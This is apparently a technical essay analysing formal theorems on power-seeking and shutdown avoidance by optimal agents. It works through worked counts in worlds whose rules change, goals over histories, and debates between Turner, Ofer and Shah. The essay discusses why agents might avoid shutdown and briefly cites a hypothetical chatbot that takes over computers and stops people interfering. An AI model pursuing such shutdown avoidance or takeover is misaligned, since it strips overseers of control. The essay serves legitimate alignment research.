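In the enlarged world, a reward function assigns a number to each pair (s, t). A goal may therefore value Off on even dates and not on odd ones, and the theorems' counts include such date-dependent goals. In the alternating world, the date is useful only for these goals, because a living agent can tell whether the date is even by checking whether it is in a. With a date-blind goal, it can therefore act optimally without a clock.

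One pair of goals shows how much the theorem relies on this larger family. Suppose a date-blind goal gives 1 to Off, 0.95 to a, 0.85 to b and 0 to c. Off earns 1 per step and living earns an average of 0.9, so the goal favours Off. The swap used for Theorem 6.13 turns this goal into a partner under which living earns 1 and Off earns an average of 0.9. But the partner is not date-blind, because it gives Off a reward of 0.95 on even dates and 0.85 on odd dates.

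On the enlarged world, each of the four values 1, 0.95, 0.85 and 0 appears twice, once for even dates and once for odd. The orbit has 8!/(2!)⁴ = 2,520 members. Living is better for 1,476 of them, Off is better for 900, and the two are equal for 144. Only 24 of the 2,520 assign values that don't depend on the date.

Random rewards give a similar answer. Suppose that each of the eight dated states has an independent reward, uniform between 0 and 1. Living beats Off when

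r(a, even) + max(r(b, odd), r(c, odd)) > r(Off, even) + r(Off, odd).

Let M be the larger of the two rewards on the left, and let S be r(Off, even) + r(Off, odd) + 1 − r(a, even), which is distributed as the sum of three independent uniform numbers. Living wins when M > S − 1. If S is above 2, which has probability 1/6, living always loses because M is at most 1. The probability that S is between 1 and 2 and living loses is 13/60. Living therefore wins with probability 1 − 1/6 − 13/60 = 37/60, or about 0.62.

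This figure also depends on how many dates can have their own rewards. The rules repeat every two dates, so they also repeat every hundred, and a modeller could just as well record the date's position in a cycle of a hundred. With independent uniform rewards, Off would then earn the average of a hundred random numbers, which is close to 1/2. Living would earn close to 7/12, because the agent can choose the better of two rewards on half the dates. Living would win about 98 per cent of the time. The whole increase comes from allowing separate rewards for more dates, since the rules and the agent's physical options are unchanged.

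Turner argues in *MDPs are not subjective* that such choices are not arbitrary, because the model is determined by how the agent encodes its observations and actions, together with the dynamics of its environment. His example is Pac-Man. Whether the "game over" screen is one state or an enormous number of them is, he says, a fact about the agent's encoding. He rejects the claim that it is many states, since reward functions would have to be able to tell them apart. If the claim were true, most reward functions would favour dying. By the same standard, the date belongs in the state if the agent's encoding includes a clock.

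A critic commenting on *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, the same post under another title, objects that this only moves the subjective choice to the encoding. Turner replies that one should consider each encoding the agent might actually have, fix a distribution over the goals one expects under that encoding, and see what the theory predicts.

That procedure seems right, but it should distinguish what an agent observes from what its goal depends on, a distinction that MDPs tend to obscure. An agent may use the date for planning while its goal ignores it. A delivery robot needs to know when the shops open, but that doesn't mean it values each shop separately for each day of the week. Because an MDP attaches rewards to states, adding the date to the state for planning also adds every date-dependent goal. Some of these goals are ordinary,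 such as wanting a report finished by Friday. Most members of a large orbit are not, since they assign unrelated values to the same state on different dates. Thorstad's objection that listing more states can change the count without changing the agent applies here too. Adding a log of the agent's past actions would enlarge the family of goals much further.

### What is left for date-blind goals

If goals must ignore the date, the useful reshuffles are those that move all the dated copies of a state together. The alternating world has 24 of these, one for each way of assigning four rewards to Off, a, b and c. None of them turns the Off pattern into a living pattern, because an agent that has switched off spends all its time in one state, a living agent divides its time between two, and a reshuffle can't turn one state into two. Theorem 6.13 therefore doesn't apply.

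Its conclusion is false, though this alone does not imply that. There are 24 ways to assign the values used earlier (1, 0.95, 0.85 and 0), one to each state. The table groups these assignments by the reward that Off receives.

| Reward in Off | What living earns | Assignments favouring living | Assignments favouring Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At most 0.9 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.95 | At most 0.925 | 0 | 6 |
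| 0.85 | 0.975, or 0.5 if a has reward 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 | Always more than 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | | 10 | 14 |

In this world, neither living nor Off is favoured for most date-blind goals. Off wins in 14 of the 24 cases, which rules out the claim for living. The claim for Off fails when one state has reward 1 and the others 0, because three members of the orbit then favour living and only one favours Off.

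Corollary 6.14 does, however, apply to living in each snapshot. If the even-date rule held for ever, the agent could settle in b, c or Off, and the corollary would apply in its strict form. If the odd-date rule held for ever, the agent could settle in a or Off. The corollary would then apply only in its weak form, and every orbit would be tied because a and Off are interchangeable. The next table compares these results with those for the alternating world.

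| World | Members favouring living | Members favouring Off | Chance that living is better, independent uniform rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-date rule for ever | 16 of 24 | 8 | 2/3 |
| Odd-date rule for ever | 12 of 24 | 12 | 1/2 |
| Alternating, date-blind goals | 10 of 24 | 14 | 7/12 |
| Alternating, date-dependent goals | 1,476 of 2,520 | 900 | 37/60 |

A result can hold in every snapshot and still fail when the snapshots follow one another. The even-date result pairs goals by swapping Off with b, while the odd-date result swaps Off with a. For date-blind goals, the same swap would have to work on every date. Date-dependent goals avoid this problem because they allow different swaps on even and odd dates.

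In the even-date snapshot, an agent can settle in a good b and never return to a. In the alternating world, an agent that stays out of Off must spend every other date in a, and a bad a lowers its average reward even if b is excellent. But Off is a single state, so an agent that likes Off can be there at every step.

### Random rewards can hide the failure

With independent uniform rewards, living is still more likely than not to beat Off. The reward in Off is uniform between 0 and 1, so the chance that living beats it equals the expected reward from living, which is (1/2 + 2/3)/2 = 7/12. Judged by this average alone, the power-seeking result still holds.

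The average holds because the orbits that favour Off are in the minority. For four distinct values, between 6 and 14 of the 24 assignments favour Off. The number reaches 14 if the second-highest value is closer to the highest than to the third, and the third is closer to the highest than to the lowest. Three values then lie fairly close together near the top, and one is much lower. If the four values are independent and uniform, this happens with probability 1/8. The orbit is tied at 12 each with probability 3/8 and favours living with probability 1/2.

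Turner and colleagues prove in an appendix that a result that holds in every orbit also holds for rewards drawn independently from the same distribution. The alternating world shows that a result can hold for independent uniform rewards without holding in every orbit. It also shows that the average depends on the distribution, which is why the orbit version is worth having.

Suppose each state's reward is −10^(100u), where u is an independent uniform number between 0 and 1. Rewards now differ by many orders of magnitude, so the worse of two rewards almost entirely determines their average. To a close approximation, living is then better only when Off is worse than both a and the better of b and c. This holds in 10 of the 24 possible rankings of the four states. The chance that living is better therefore falls to about 5/12, and Off is now more likely to be the better choice. For agents whose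 possible outcomes include rare disasters, this distribution may be at least as natural as the uniform one.

The same ranking condition describes an agent that plans with snapshots, treating the current rules as permanent. Lecarpentier and Rachelson study an agent that knows the current rules but has no forecast of how they will change, and they note that values calculated from a snapshot differ from the true ones. Suppose such an agent plans with snapshots in the alternating world. On date 0 it switches off if Off is better than both b and c. If it survives, on date 1 it switches off if Off is better than a. Since it can't undo the decision, one unfavourable snapshot is enough to switch it off permanently. With independent uniform rewards it stays alive with probability 5/12, compared with 7/12 for an agent that acts optimally on the true schedule. Its survival probability is also lower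 than it would be if either snapshot's rules were permanent, even though on every date it follows the optimal policy for one of the snapshots.

### A fixed world with the same problem

The orbit count also fails in worlds with fixed rules, so changing rules don't explain the failure. In one such world, state a always leads to b or c, both b and c always lead back to a, and the agent can always switch off. An agent that starts in a has the same futures as in the alternating world. For date-blind goals, the 24 assignments therefore divide in the same way, with 14 favouring Off and 10 favouring living.

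This result doesn't contradict the published theorems, because this world doesn't meet their conditions. Corollary 6.14 requires a second state in which the agent can remain, but here the agent can remain only in Off. Theorem 6.13 requires a copy of the Off pattern among the living patterns, and there is none. These conditions fail because a living agent has to keep moving, which can happen whether or not the rules change.

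The condition is easier to overlook when the rules change. In the fixed world, it is clear from the arrows that a living agent never stays put. In the alternating world, each date's rules let a living agent stay put in at least one state (b or c on even dates, a on odd dates), but no state allows this on two consecutive dates.

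## What holds for goals over whole histories?

For goals over complete histories, the counting result still holds when the rules change, provided the agent's observations are deterministic. It fails if goals can also depend on the agent's own actions.

### A rule that depends on the whole past

Turner extended the theorems to such goals in 2021. In his model, the agent takes one of finitely many actions at each of N steps and then receives one of finitely many observations. The observation at step t has probability E(o_t | a_1, o_1, …, a_t), which may depend on every earlier action and observation. A utility function u assigns each complete observation history (o_1, …, o_N) a number, which need not be a sum of rewards.

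Turner wanted to drop the assumption that the agent sees the full state. But his model also covers changing rules, because the length of the agent's history determines the time step. For example, an agent that has made six observations must be at step seven. A transition function T_t(s, a) is therefore a special case of E, whether or not the schedule repeats.

The model's drawback is that it needs a deadline. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* also allows whole trajectories as outcomes, but Turner and Tadepalli say they don't yet see how to apply their main counting theorem to partially observable worlds with infinitely many states.

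### Counting pixel histories

In Turner's example, the agent sees a black-and-white image of 100 × 100 pixels and flips one pixel on each of 50 steps. If it flips pixel 1 on the first step, it "dies": its later actions have no effect on what it sees, so only one history is possible. If it flips pixel 2 instead, it can flip any of the 10,000 pixels on each of the remaining 49 steps. Each sequence of choices produces a different series of images, so there are 10,000^49 = 10^196 possible histories.

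Let h_0 be the one history that follows death, and let h_1, …, h_k be the k histories that follow the other action. Suppose that the utility function u strictly favours death, meaning that u(h_0) is higher than each of u(h_1), …, u(h_k). Swapping the values of h_0 and h_i, for any i from 1 to k, gives a utility function that strictly favours the other action, because h_i now has the highest value.

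The k swaps give k different utility functions, since each puts the highest value in a different place. Swaps applied to two different utility functions that favour death also give different results, because the position of the highest value determines which swap to undo. So if M members of an orbit strictly favour death, at least kM strictly favour the other action. M is therefore at most 1/(k + 1) of the orbit, and at least k/(k + 1) of the permuted utility functions weakly favour the action that leaves k histories.

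In the pixel example, the share of exceptions is at most 1/(10^196 + 1). If no two histories have the same utility, the share is exactly 1/(10^196 + 1), because the highest of the k + 1 values appears equally often in each position.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* proves a more general version. If one set of options contains n copies of another, at least n/(n + 1) of every orbit weakly favours the larger set. The swaps must leave the agent's full set of options unchanged, as they always do when they exchange two histories the agent could bring about.

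Turner also considers a first action that leaves the agent alive but restricts it to flipping one of two pixels from then on. This leaves 2^49 histories, or about 5.6 × 10^14. He says at least 10^182 copies of this set fit into the 10^196 histories available otherwise. The division gives about 1.8 × 10^181, so his figure is slightly too high, though the difference hardly matters at this scale.

He conjectured a sharper bound for such cases. If one action leaves m options and another leaves k, with m no greater than k, then at least k/(k + m) of every orbit should weakly favour the second action. This is easy to prove for histories without randomness. Across an orbit, the highest of the k + m values falls in each position equally often, and ties can only reduce the share that strictly favours the first action.

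### Why changing rules do no harm here

When goals are defined over whole histories, any history can be swapped with any other, so the argument uses the rules only to count the histories each action leaves possible. When rewards are on states instead, a single swap has to match whole futures through every regime.

We can apply this to the earlier two-room example, in which the agent can stay in R2 but not L2 before date 4, and in L2 but not R2 from date 4 on. Suppose the agent observes its state on every date up to a final date. We worked out the following counts by hand from the rules.

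| Last date observed | Histories after going left | Histories after going right | Share favouring left, if all utilities differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| 6 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| 7 | 40 | 32 | 56% |
| 10 | 320 | 136 | 70% |
| 20 | 327,680 | 16,724 | 95% |

For history-based utilities, the favoured direction depends on the deadline, whereas for state-based rewards it depended on the discount rate. The count determines this direction for any schedule, even an irregular one.

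A commenter on Turner's result noted a similar phenomenon in computer chess, called the Beal effect. A chess program that assigns random scores to positions still plays better the further ahead it searches. Moves that lead to more positions are more likely to lead to one with an extreme score, so the program tends to keep its pieces mobile, which is usually good chess.

### What chance spoils

If the environment is random, a policy selects a lottery over histories. Swapping histories changes which history gets which probability, but not the probabilities themselves. Another commenter asked Turner about a case in which one action always leads to a lottery over three equally likely histories, and another always leads to a lottery over two equally likely histories. No swap can turn one lottery into the other, because the probabilities are thirds in the first and halves in the second. Turner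 agreed that the theorem then needs a matching condition, and said that without one it "would prove way too much".

A small example, which is not Turner's, shows how random changes in the rules can make the result fail. If the agent shuts down, the history is always the same, a blank screen. If it stays alive, it chooses between two rooms, and then a coin toss decides which of two sets of rules applies. Each room therefore has two equally likely histories, making four in all.

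Suppose the five histories have utilities −1, −10, −100, −1,000 and −10,000 in some order. Of the 120 possible assignments, 64 favour shutting down and 56 favour staying alive. Shutting down has the advantage because a room's average depends mostly on the worse of its two histories, while the blank screen is a single history. In another orbit, where one history has utility 1 and the rest have 0, staying alive is better in four cases out of five. So neither action is favoured for most utility functions, even though staying alive offers four times as many histories and a choice between rooms.

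If the agent could see on the screen after shutdown which rules had come into force, shutting down would also lead to a lottery over two equally likely histories. Each room would then offer a copy of that lottery, and at least two-thirds of every orbit would weakly favour staying alive. The same pairing works for any random change that the agent can't influence and that every history records, at least when the alternative is an action that ends the agent's control.

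### Goals about the final image

The shares are so extreme because there are so many histories. Turner gives a smaller example with a four-pixel image, again over 50 steps. Flipping pixel 2 first leaves 4^49, or about 3 × 10^29, histories. He then models the same world as an MDP in which the agent observes the time and whether it is alive, and stays in its final state forever. For an agent that maximises average reward, only the final state matters. Turner counts one final state after death and 16 after survival, one for each possible image, and concludes that at least 16/17 of every orbit weakly favours survival.

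However, the agent can't reach all 16 images, because it flips exactly one pixel per step. Each flip changes whether the number of black pixels is odd or even, so after 50 flips the number is odd if it started odd and even if it started even. The agent can reach all eight images that fit this pattern, so the correct bound is 8/9. Adding an action that flips nothing would make all 16 images reachable. Turner's comparison still holds, since 8/9 is even further below the figure for whole histories.

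Changing rules can also weaken the guarantee more for goals about the final image than for goals over whole histories. Suppose a new rule on step 50 turns every living agent's image white. Survival and death then lead to one final image each, so the guaranteed share falls to a half. The guarantee for goals over histories barely changes, because there are still 4^48 histories after survival, or about 8 × 10^28.

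Turner and Tadepalli use final-observation goals in an example from the video game Montezuma's Revenge. They argue that an agent that leaves the first room could see far more different screens at step 1,000 than one that stays, so most goals about the final screen favour leaving. If the game's rules changed along the way, one would have to count the screens available at step 1,000 under the actual schedule of rules, because a count based on the opening rules could be wrong.

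### When the goal can depend on actions

Suppose that utility may depend on the agent's actions as well as its observations. In a deterministic environment, the actions determine the observations, so there is one complete record for each sequence of actions. In the pixel world, a dead agent still selects a pixel at every step, and the record includes these selections even though they don't affect the image. With 10,000 pixels, there are now 10^196 possible records after either first action.

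The pairing argument therefore works in both directions, so the two actions are tied in every orbit. Turner concludes that, without further assumptions about goals, optimal behaviour would tend to look like random twitching. He doesn't expect random environments to produce any interesting tendency either.

Changing the rules can't restore the result in the deterministic case. If the agent always has the same number of actions to choose from, a rule change affects what each action sequence leads to but not how many sequences there are.

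Turner also notes that a goal over actions becomes a goal over observations if each observation displays the agent's previous action. Adding this information to the observations is therefore enough to change the result from a near-certainty to a tie.

### The blog that no one reads

Ofer, a commenter on Turner's work, had raised this problem for state-based rewards. In an example that Turner quotes in *MDPs are not subjective*, a student writes about every action in a blog that no one reads, and the modeller includes the blog in the state. Different sequences of actions then never lead to the same state, and the graph becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every point. If each state's reward is an independent draw from the same distribution, POWER is equal everywhere, because the agent faces an identical tree wherever it stands. (If there is a deadline, this is true only of states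 on the same date.)

Adding the date to the state gives a living agent more distinct futures than a dead one, while adding an action log gives both the same number. With dates, an agent that is off on date 10 is in the same state however it got there, whereas a log creates a separate state for each sequence of actions that leads there.

Turner accepts Ofer's construction and agrees that most goals over the enlarged set of states don't favour any particular kind of action. But he argues that these goals are unusually expressive. Any sequence of actions can be made optimal by giving reward 1 when the log begins with that sequence and 0 otherwise. He argues that this is much harder with ordinary states, and challenges Ofer to write a state-based reward function that makes Pac-Man begin by circling the level counterclockwise. If the goals instead come from the original family, which ignores the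 log, optimal behaviour is the same as before and the result about shutdown avoidance still holds.

Ofer replies that the log may be a tiny part of a very complex world and has no influence on the rest of it, so adding it shouldn't affect whether agents seek power. Such a log could also exist without anyone adding it deliberately, since a security camera might record everything a robot does. Turner answers that a dead robot can no longer affect the recording, whereas Ofer's log "supernaturally" keeps listing the agent's choices after the agent has been blown up. Ofer responds that a robot could be shut in a box from which it can't influence the outside world. If the box is small enough, this is practically equivalent to death, yet the robot's choices still leave traces inside.

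More generally, Ofer says, all that matters is whether one can work out the agent's past actions from the current state. He claims that one can do this in any deterministic, time-reversible world, unless several actions have the same effect. His claim requires "time-reversible" to mean that each state determines the state before it without any information about the action taken. In the four-pixel world, the agent can reverse any flip by repeating it, but the image after two flips doesn't show which pixel the agent flipped first. The 16 possible sequences of two flips lead to only seven different images.

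Turner agrees that a time-reversible world gives the same result as a goal over actions if the agent can see the whole state. If it sees only part of the state, goals over its observations may again favour keeping control. A world may therefore contain a perfect record of the agent's actions without affecting the count, as long as the agent's goal can't depend on that record.

The disagreement is partly about what "most goals" should mean. Ofer also describes a model as detailed as the real world, in which a chatbot earns reward for the money a customer pays. The chatbot's best strategy might be to take over computers and stop people from interfering, even if the state records every message it has sent. Turner replies that this example involves one reward function, whereas instrumental convergence is a claim about most of them. Ofer would weight reward functions by how likely an AI is to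 have them, and would give more weight to simple ones.

Turner is right about the count, but Ofer seems right that it is a poor guide to behaviour. As with the date, adding the log changes which goals we count but not how an agent with one of the original goals behaves. Critics, including Thorstad in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, have asked more broadly how much we can learn from such theorems about the risks from AI.

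Weighting goals by simplicity doesn't automatically restore the result for observation histories either. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the original paper, suggested that each of the k swapped utility functions would be only slightly more complex than the original. Suppose each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves its weight. Identifying one of k swaps takes about log₂ k bits, which reduces each swapped function's weight by a factor of about k and cancels the advantage of having k of them. The program that performs the swap takes further bits. Ofer pointed out that it must describe the environment, which would take well over 100 bits, and Shah withdrew the argument. If the rules change, the program must also describe the schedule. The failure of this argument doesn't show that simple goals favour shutdown.

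In a note added to his history result in 2023, Turner said he still considered its narrow technical claims correct, but called it practically irrelevant to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. He argued that reward functions are not a trained system's goals and that real policies are not optimal.

The table below compares the four kinds of goal in the alternating world, where a living agent is in *a* on even dates and in *b* or *c* on odd ones. The first two rows compare staying alive with being off in the long run. The last two compare going to *b* on date 0 with switching off. In those two rows, the process lasts ten steps and the agent presses one of three buttons at each step, even when off. The counts in the last column come from working through the rules by hand.

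| What the goal can value | What follows when the rules change | In the alternating world |
|---|---|---|
| States, with the same value on every date | No general guarantee, because one swap must match whole futures across all dates | Neither is favoured. In one orbit, 10 members favour living and 14 favour Off |
| Dated states | The published theorems apply if the enlarged world is finite and has the required symmetries | Living is favoured. In one orbit, 1,476 members favour living and 900 favour Off |
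| Observation histories | With a deadline and no randomness, an action that leaves k histories is weakly favoured over one that leaves m by at least k/(k + m) of every orbit. With randomness, the lotteries must match | Going to b leaves 62 histories and switching off leaves one, so at least 62/63 of every orbit weakly favours b |
| Histories that include actions | No tendency in a deterministic world, whatever the schedule, if the number of available actions is always the same | Each choice leaves 19,683 records, so every orbit is tied |

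## What happens to the results about the long run and shutdown?

Theorem 6.13 and the shutdown corollary compare the long-run shares of time an agent spends in each state, and these shares may not exist when the rules change. For goals that ignore the date, a guarantee about shutdown still holds if an agent that has not been shut down can reach a state and remain there. The worked examples below and the test for shutdown are short derivations from the definitions, not published results.

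### An average that never settles

In one example world, the agent moves between two living states, X and Y, and has no influence over its movements. The rules keep it in X for 1 step, in Y for 2, in X for 4, in Y for 8, and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. If X has reward 1 and Y has reward 0, the running average reward falls to 1/3 at the end of every Y block (1/3, 5/15, 21/63) and climbs back to about 2/3 at the end of each later X block (5/7, 21/31). The average never settles, because each block is longer than all the earlier ones put together.

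Turner and colleagues define long-run shares by multiplying a policy's discounted visit distribution by 1 − γ and letting γ approach 1. Discounting makes the swings smaller but doesn't remove them. In the doubling world, the discounted average reward is (γ − γ² + γ⁴ − γ⁸ + …)/γ, which keeps moving between about 0.497 and 0.503 as γ approaches 1. If each block is a hundred times as long as the last, the discounted average swings between about 0.05 and 0.95. Hardy and Littlewood proved that when rewards are bounded, the running average has a limit exactly when the discounted average does.

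The theory can leave out such patterns when the rules are fixed, because some stationary policy always does at least as well. But no policy can avoid a pattern that the rules themselves produce. Cao (2015), in *Optimization of Average Rewards of Time Nonhomogeneous Markov Chains*, lists stationarity and periodicity among the notions that no longer apply once transition probabilities depend on time.

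POWER can also fail to have a limit as γ approaches 1 when the rules change over time. Turner and colleagues prove that in a fixed environment, POWER varies continuously with γ up to and including γ = 1, where it depends only on the recurrent state distributions. But suppose an agent can choose between two states during odd-numbered blocks of time and must stay in a third state during even-numbered blocks, with each block a hundred times as long as the last. If rewards are independent and uniform, the agent's POWER at the start oscillates between about 0.51 and 0.66 as γ approaches 1.

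### Lower and upper averages

An obvious fix is to use either the lower average, which is the lowest level the running average keeps returning to, or the upper average, which is the highest such level. Both exist whenever rewards are bounded. In the doubling world, they are 1/3 and 2/3.

Whether we compare lower or upper long-run averages can change which option is better in most cases. If we add a permanent state, Off, to the doubling world, we can assign the rewards 1, 1/2 and 0 to Off, X and Y in six ways. Off is better in the two cases where it has reward 1, and living is better in the two where Off has reward 0. In the other two, Off earns 1/2 while the running average from living keeps swinging between 1/3 and 2/3. Off is therefore better in four of the six cases in this orbit if we compare lower averages, but in only two if we compare upper averages.

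Neither average is linear in the rewards. A goal that rewards only X has a lower average of 1/3, and so does a goal that rewards only Y. The sum of the two goals gives reward 1 at every step, so its lower average is 1, but linearity would require 2/3. In a fixed world, the long-run value of a policy is found by multiplying each state's reward by the share of time spent there and adding the results. No set of shares could produce all three of the lower averages above.

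Randomising can also raise an agent's lower average. Suppose an agent first enters either X or Y, and the environment then moves it to the other state at the end of each block. Only X has a reward. Whichever state the agent enters first, its lower average is 1/3. If it chooses by tossing a coin, its expected reward is 1/2 on every date, so the lower average of its expected rewards is also 1/2. More generally, Cao (2021) points out in *Optimization of Average Rewards* that lower averages are non-linear, and so are not well defined for branching states except under a special condition. Wachs, Schochetman and Smith, in *Average Optimality in Nonhomogeneous Infinite Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, cite an earlier result that randomised strategies can do better than non-randomised ones when the objective is the upper limit of average costs, which corresponds to the lower average of rewards.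 Turner and colleagues consider only policies that don't randomise, and this restriction can matter with lower averages.

The pairing argument still works because it doesn't depend on linearity. Relabelling the states in both a future and a goal doesn't change the sequence of rewards, so the lower and upper averages stay the same.

For example, suppose that a left room has two states that change places in doubling blocks, and that a right room has two states like these plus a third, Z, where the agent can stay. The right room contains a copy of the left, so most reward functions favour going right over going left, whichever average one uses. This isn't always a tie, since among the goals that reward just one of these five states, three favour right and two favour left.

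Two futures have the same lower and upper averages for every goal if the differences between the shares of time they have spent in each state shrink to zero. The copies therefore don't need to match date by date, and early detours don't affect these averages.

### Is there always a best policy?

*Average optimality for Markov decision processes in Borel spaces* notes that some stationary policy always maximises average reward when the rules are fixed and there are finitely many states and actions. With countably infinitely many states, an optimal policy may not exist. Adding the date to the state produces a model with countably infinitely many states if the schedule never repeats or settles.

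A world with three states shows how a goal can have no optimal policy. An agent waits at a crossing. If it crosses on day t, it ends up in Off with probability 1/(t + 2), and otherwise it reaches a garden where it stays for ever. The garden has reward 1 and the other states have reward 0. Crossing on day 0 earns an expected long-run average of 1/2, crossing on day 98 earns 0.99, and crossing a day later is always better. But an agent that waits for ever earns nothing. Since no policy is optimal for this goal, a count of the goals that make an action optimal would leave it out. The pairing argument avoids this problem because it compares the values that plans can approach.

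Operations researchers have found conditions under which a best policy exists even when the rules of the environment change over time. The main conditions either rule out permanent shutdown or guarantee it.

*Existence and Discovery of Average Optimal Solutions in Deterministic Infinite Horizon Optimization* (Schochetman and Smith, 1997) studies problems without randomness in which costs and available decisions vary over time. It calls a plan efficient if no other plan reaches any of the same states at lower cost. Efficient plans always exist, and they minimise long-run average cost if the decision-maker can join any other feasible path within a fixed number of steps from any state it might be in. This condition fails if an agent can shut down permanently, because it can't then join a path on which it is still running.

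Wachs and colleagues extend this work to random transitions. They require that, for any two states and any policy, the probability distributions for the next state overlap by at least some fixed amount. Off always leads back to Off, so every living state must have at least some fixed chance of shutdown at every step, whatever the agent does. A living agent would then be certain to shut down eventually, so there would be no long-run alternative to compare with shutdown.

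A more recent theorem has the same consequence. *Long run control of nonhomogeneous Markov processes* (Stettner, 2025) proves that a policy maximising the lower average exists under a weaker mixing condition, which allows some dates with no overlap as long as the effect of the starting state fades over time. Under this condition, the best long-run average is the same from every starting state. That cannot be true when one starting state is permanent shutdown and an agent that is still running could earn more.

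Under the same kind of condition, long finite problems reliably approximate endless ones. According to *Optimal average value convergence in nonhomogeneous Markov decision processes* (1994), the best averages over finite horizons converge to the best infinite-horizon average under the Doeblin condition, another mixing requirement. Schochetman and Smith warn that without such a condition, the finite-horizon averages may not converge at all. In the doubling world, planning for 31 steps gives an average of about 0.68, while planning for 63 gives 0.33.

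These theorems don't refute the shutdown results for changing worlds, but they provide little support for them. One has to look at particular schedules or argue about shutdown directly.

### Schedules that repeat and rules that settle

If the schedule repeats, the enlarged world is finite, so long-run shares and optimal policies exist. For date-blind goals, we can add up the time spent in each state across all positions in the cycle. This gives a finite list of possible shares, and value is again linear in the rewards. The pairing argument works wherever that list contains the necessary copy, but the list for the alternating world lacks it.

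If the rules stop changing on date K, the agent's long-run options are those of the final snapshot, starting from the states it can be in on that date. Earlier rules matter only because they determine which states those are. In the example where two rooms trade places, the late rules let an agent stay in L2 but not in R2, and the agent can't change rooms after its first move. Going left is therefore favoured over going right under average reward, even though the early rules still apply when the agent chooses.

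When rules approach a limit without reaching it, the limit alone doesn't determine whether an agent survives. Suppose that on each date t from 2 onwards, the rules shut a living agent down with probability 1/t². The agent then survives for ever with probability 1/2. If the probability is 1/t instead, the agent is certain to be shut down eventually. In both cases the rules approach the same snapshot, in which they never shut the agent down. *Nonstationary Markov decision problems with converging parameters* (Federgruen and Schweitzer, 1981) shows that a modified form of value iteration, a standard planning method, finds optimal policies when estimates of a problem's parameters converge. This result helps a planner solve the limiting problem, but it doesn't predict what happens to an agent while the rules are still changing.

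### A test for shutdown

For date-blind goals, a simple test works even if long-run shares don't exist for every policy. It assumes that shutdown is permanent and that n living states are holdable. A state is holdable if the agent can reach it with certainty by some date and stay there from then on, whatever changes the schedule brings, even if staying takes different actions on different dates. Shutdown is strictly best if ending up in Off earns a higher long-run average than any plan for staying alive.

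Then shutdown is strictly best for at most 1/(n + 1) of the ways of reassigning the rewards among the states.

An agent that reaches a holdable state h and stays there has a long-run average reward of r(h), and an agent in Off has an average of r(Off). If shutdown is strictly best, r(Off) must therefore be higher than the reward of each of the n holdable states. Across all reassignments, the highest of these n + 1 rewards is equally likely to fall on each state. Without ties, Off therefore has the highest reward in 1/(n + 1) of the reassignments, and ties can only reduce the fraction in which it is strictly highest.

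As with observation histories, swapping Off with each of the n holdable states gives n different partners, so in every orbit at least n members favour living for each one that favours shutdown. When n is 1, at least as many members favour living as favour shutdown, which matches the weak form of Corollary 6.14.

A state passes the test if an agent can reach it in time and if, from some date onwards, every date's rules let the agent stay there. In the example where the rooms trade places, an agent can stay in L1 and R1 on every date, in L2 from date 4 onwards, and in R2 only before date 4. Three living states (L1, R1 and L2) are therefore holdable, so at most a quarter of the reassignments make shutdown strictly best.

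A state can still count as holdable when the rules briefly interrupt the agent's stay, even on a schedule that never repeats. Suppose the rules eject the agent at every time step that is a square number and let it return on the next step. The fraction of time it spends away shrinks to zero, so its long-run average reward equals that state's reward.

A long-run average isn't affected by any finite stretch of time, so an agent that favours Off does equally well by shutting down on date 0 or date 1,000. Wachs and colleagues note that a plan can begin with poor decisions and still have the best possible average. The test is therefore about where agents end up. But it also restricts the first move of agents that favour living, because they can't recover from a permanent shutdown.

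The result also holds for agents that discount future reward, if they are patient enough, at least in orbits where all the reward values differ. Suppose that rewards are between 0 and 1, that any two differ by at least 0.1, and that the agent can reach every holdable state by date 10. If a holdable state has a higher reward than Off, then for any γ above 0.99 the gain from staying there outweighs even nine steps of zero reward on the way. Shutting down immediately is then strictly best for at most 1/(n + 1) of the reassignments. The 0.99 threshold doesn't depend on how the rules change later, as long as the states remain holdable.

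### When the agent has to keep moving

If the rules never let a living agent stay in one state, n is 0 and the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. For example, suppose that the rules take a living agent through nine states in a repeating cycle, while Off is a single permanent state. If one of the ten states has reward 0 and the others have reward 1, shutdown is strictly best for nine of the ten choices of that state, because a living agent keeps returning to the state with reward 0 unless that state is Off. If one state has reward 1 and the others have reward 0, living is better in nine cases out of ten. Neither option is favoured for most reward functions.

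Having more places to go doesn't necessarily restore the guarantee. Suppose the agent can choose at the start between two such loops of nine states, and two of the 19 states (the 18 in the loops plus Off) have reward 0 while the rest have reward 1. There are 171 ways to place the zeros. Shutdown is better in the 81 cases where each loop contains one zero, and living is better in the 18 cases where Off has reward 0. The remaining 72 cases are ties, because both zeros are in the same loop and the agent can choose the other loop.

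Whether an agent can stay in one state also depends on how the states are defined. If a state is defined only by which building a robot is in, a robot that remains in one building stays in a single state. If the state also includes the robot's battery level, the robot passes through many states each day, and by this test there may no longer be any state it can stay in.

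## Does the number of reachable options still mean anything?

The number of reachable options is still informative when the rules change, but only if it is calculated by applying the rules in the order they take effect. A count based on the rules at a single date can be too high or too low. Even a correct count is a rough guide, because it doesn't reflect how long each option lasts or how likely the agent is to get it. All figures for the corridor, lock and door worlds below come from working through their rules by hand, not from published sources.

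### A rough guide even when the rules are fixed

In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2019), describes a student who can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third. The student can still go to college after trade school, so starting with trade school keeps all three careers available, while starting with college keeps only two. Yet if every way of rewarding the careers is equally likely, the student goes straight to college two-thirds of the time, because only one of the three careers requires trade school.

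This matches the earlier example from Turner and colleagues, in which an action leads to more POWER but is optimal less often. With independent uniform rewards, trade school has POWER 3/4, the average reward of the best of three careers, and college has POWER 2/3. Trade school has both more reachable careers and more POWER, but most goals favour college. A student who wants one of the college careers gains nothing from trade school and loses time there.

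According to TurnTrout, the example rules out a theorem that agents simply head for the future states with the most power, because what is optimal also depends on where the agent starts.

An early version of the theory connected POWER with how often a path is optimal. According to Shah's summary in a comment on the post, a set of paths that contributes 2K times as much POWER as another must be optimal at least K times as often. TurnTrout concedes that this is "a bit tautological", since working out the contributions requires first knowing how often each path is optimal.

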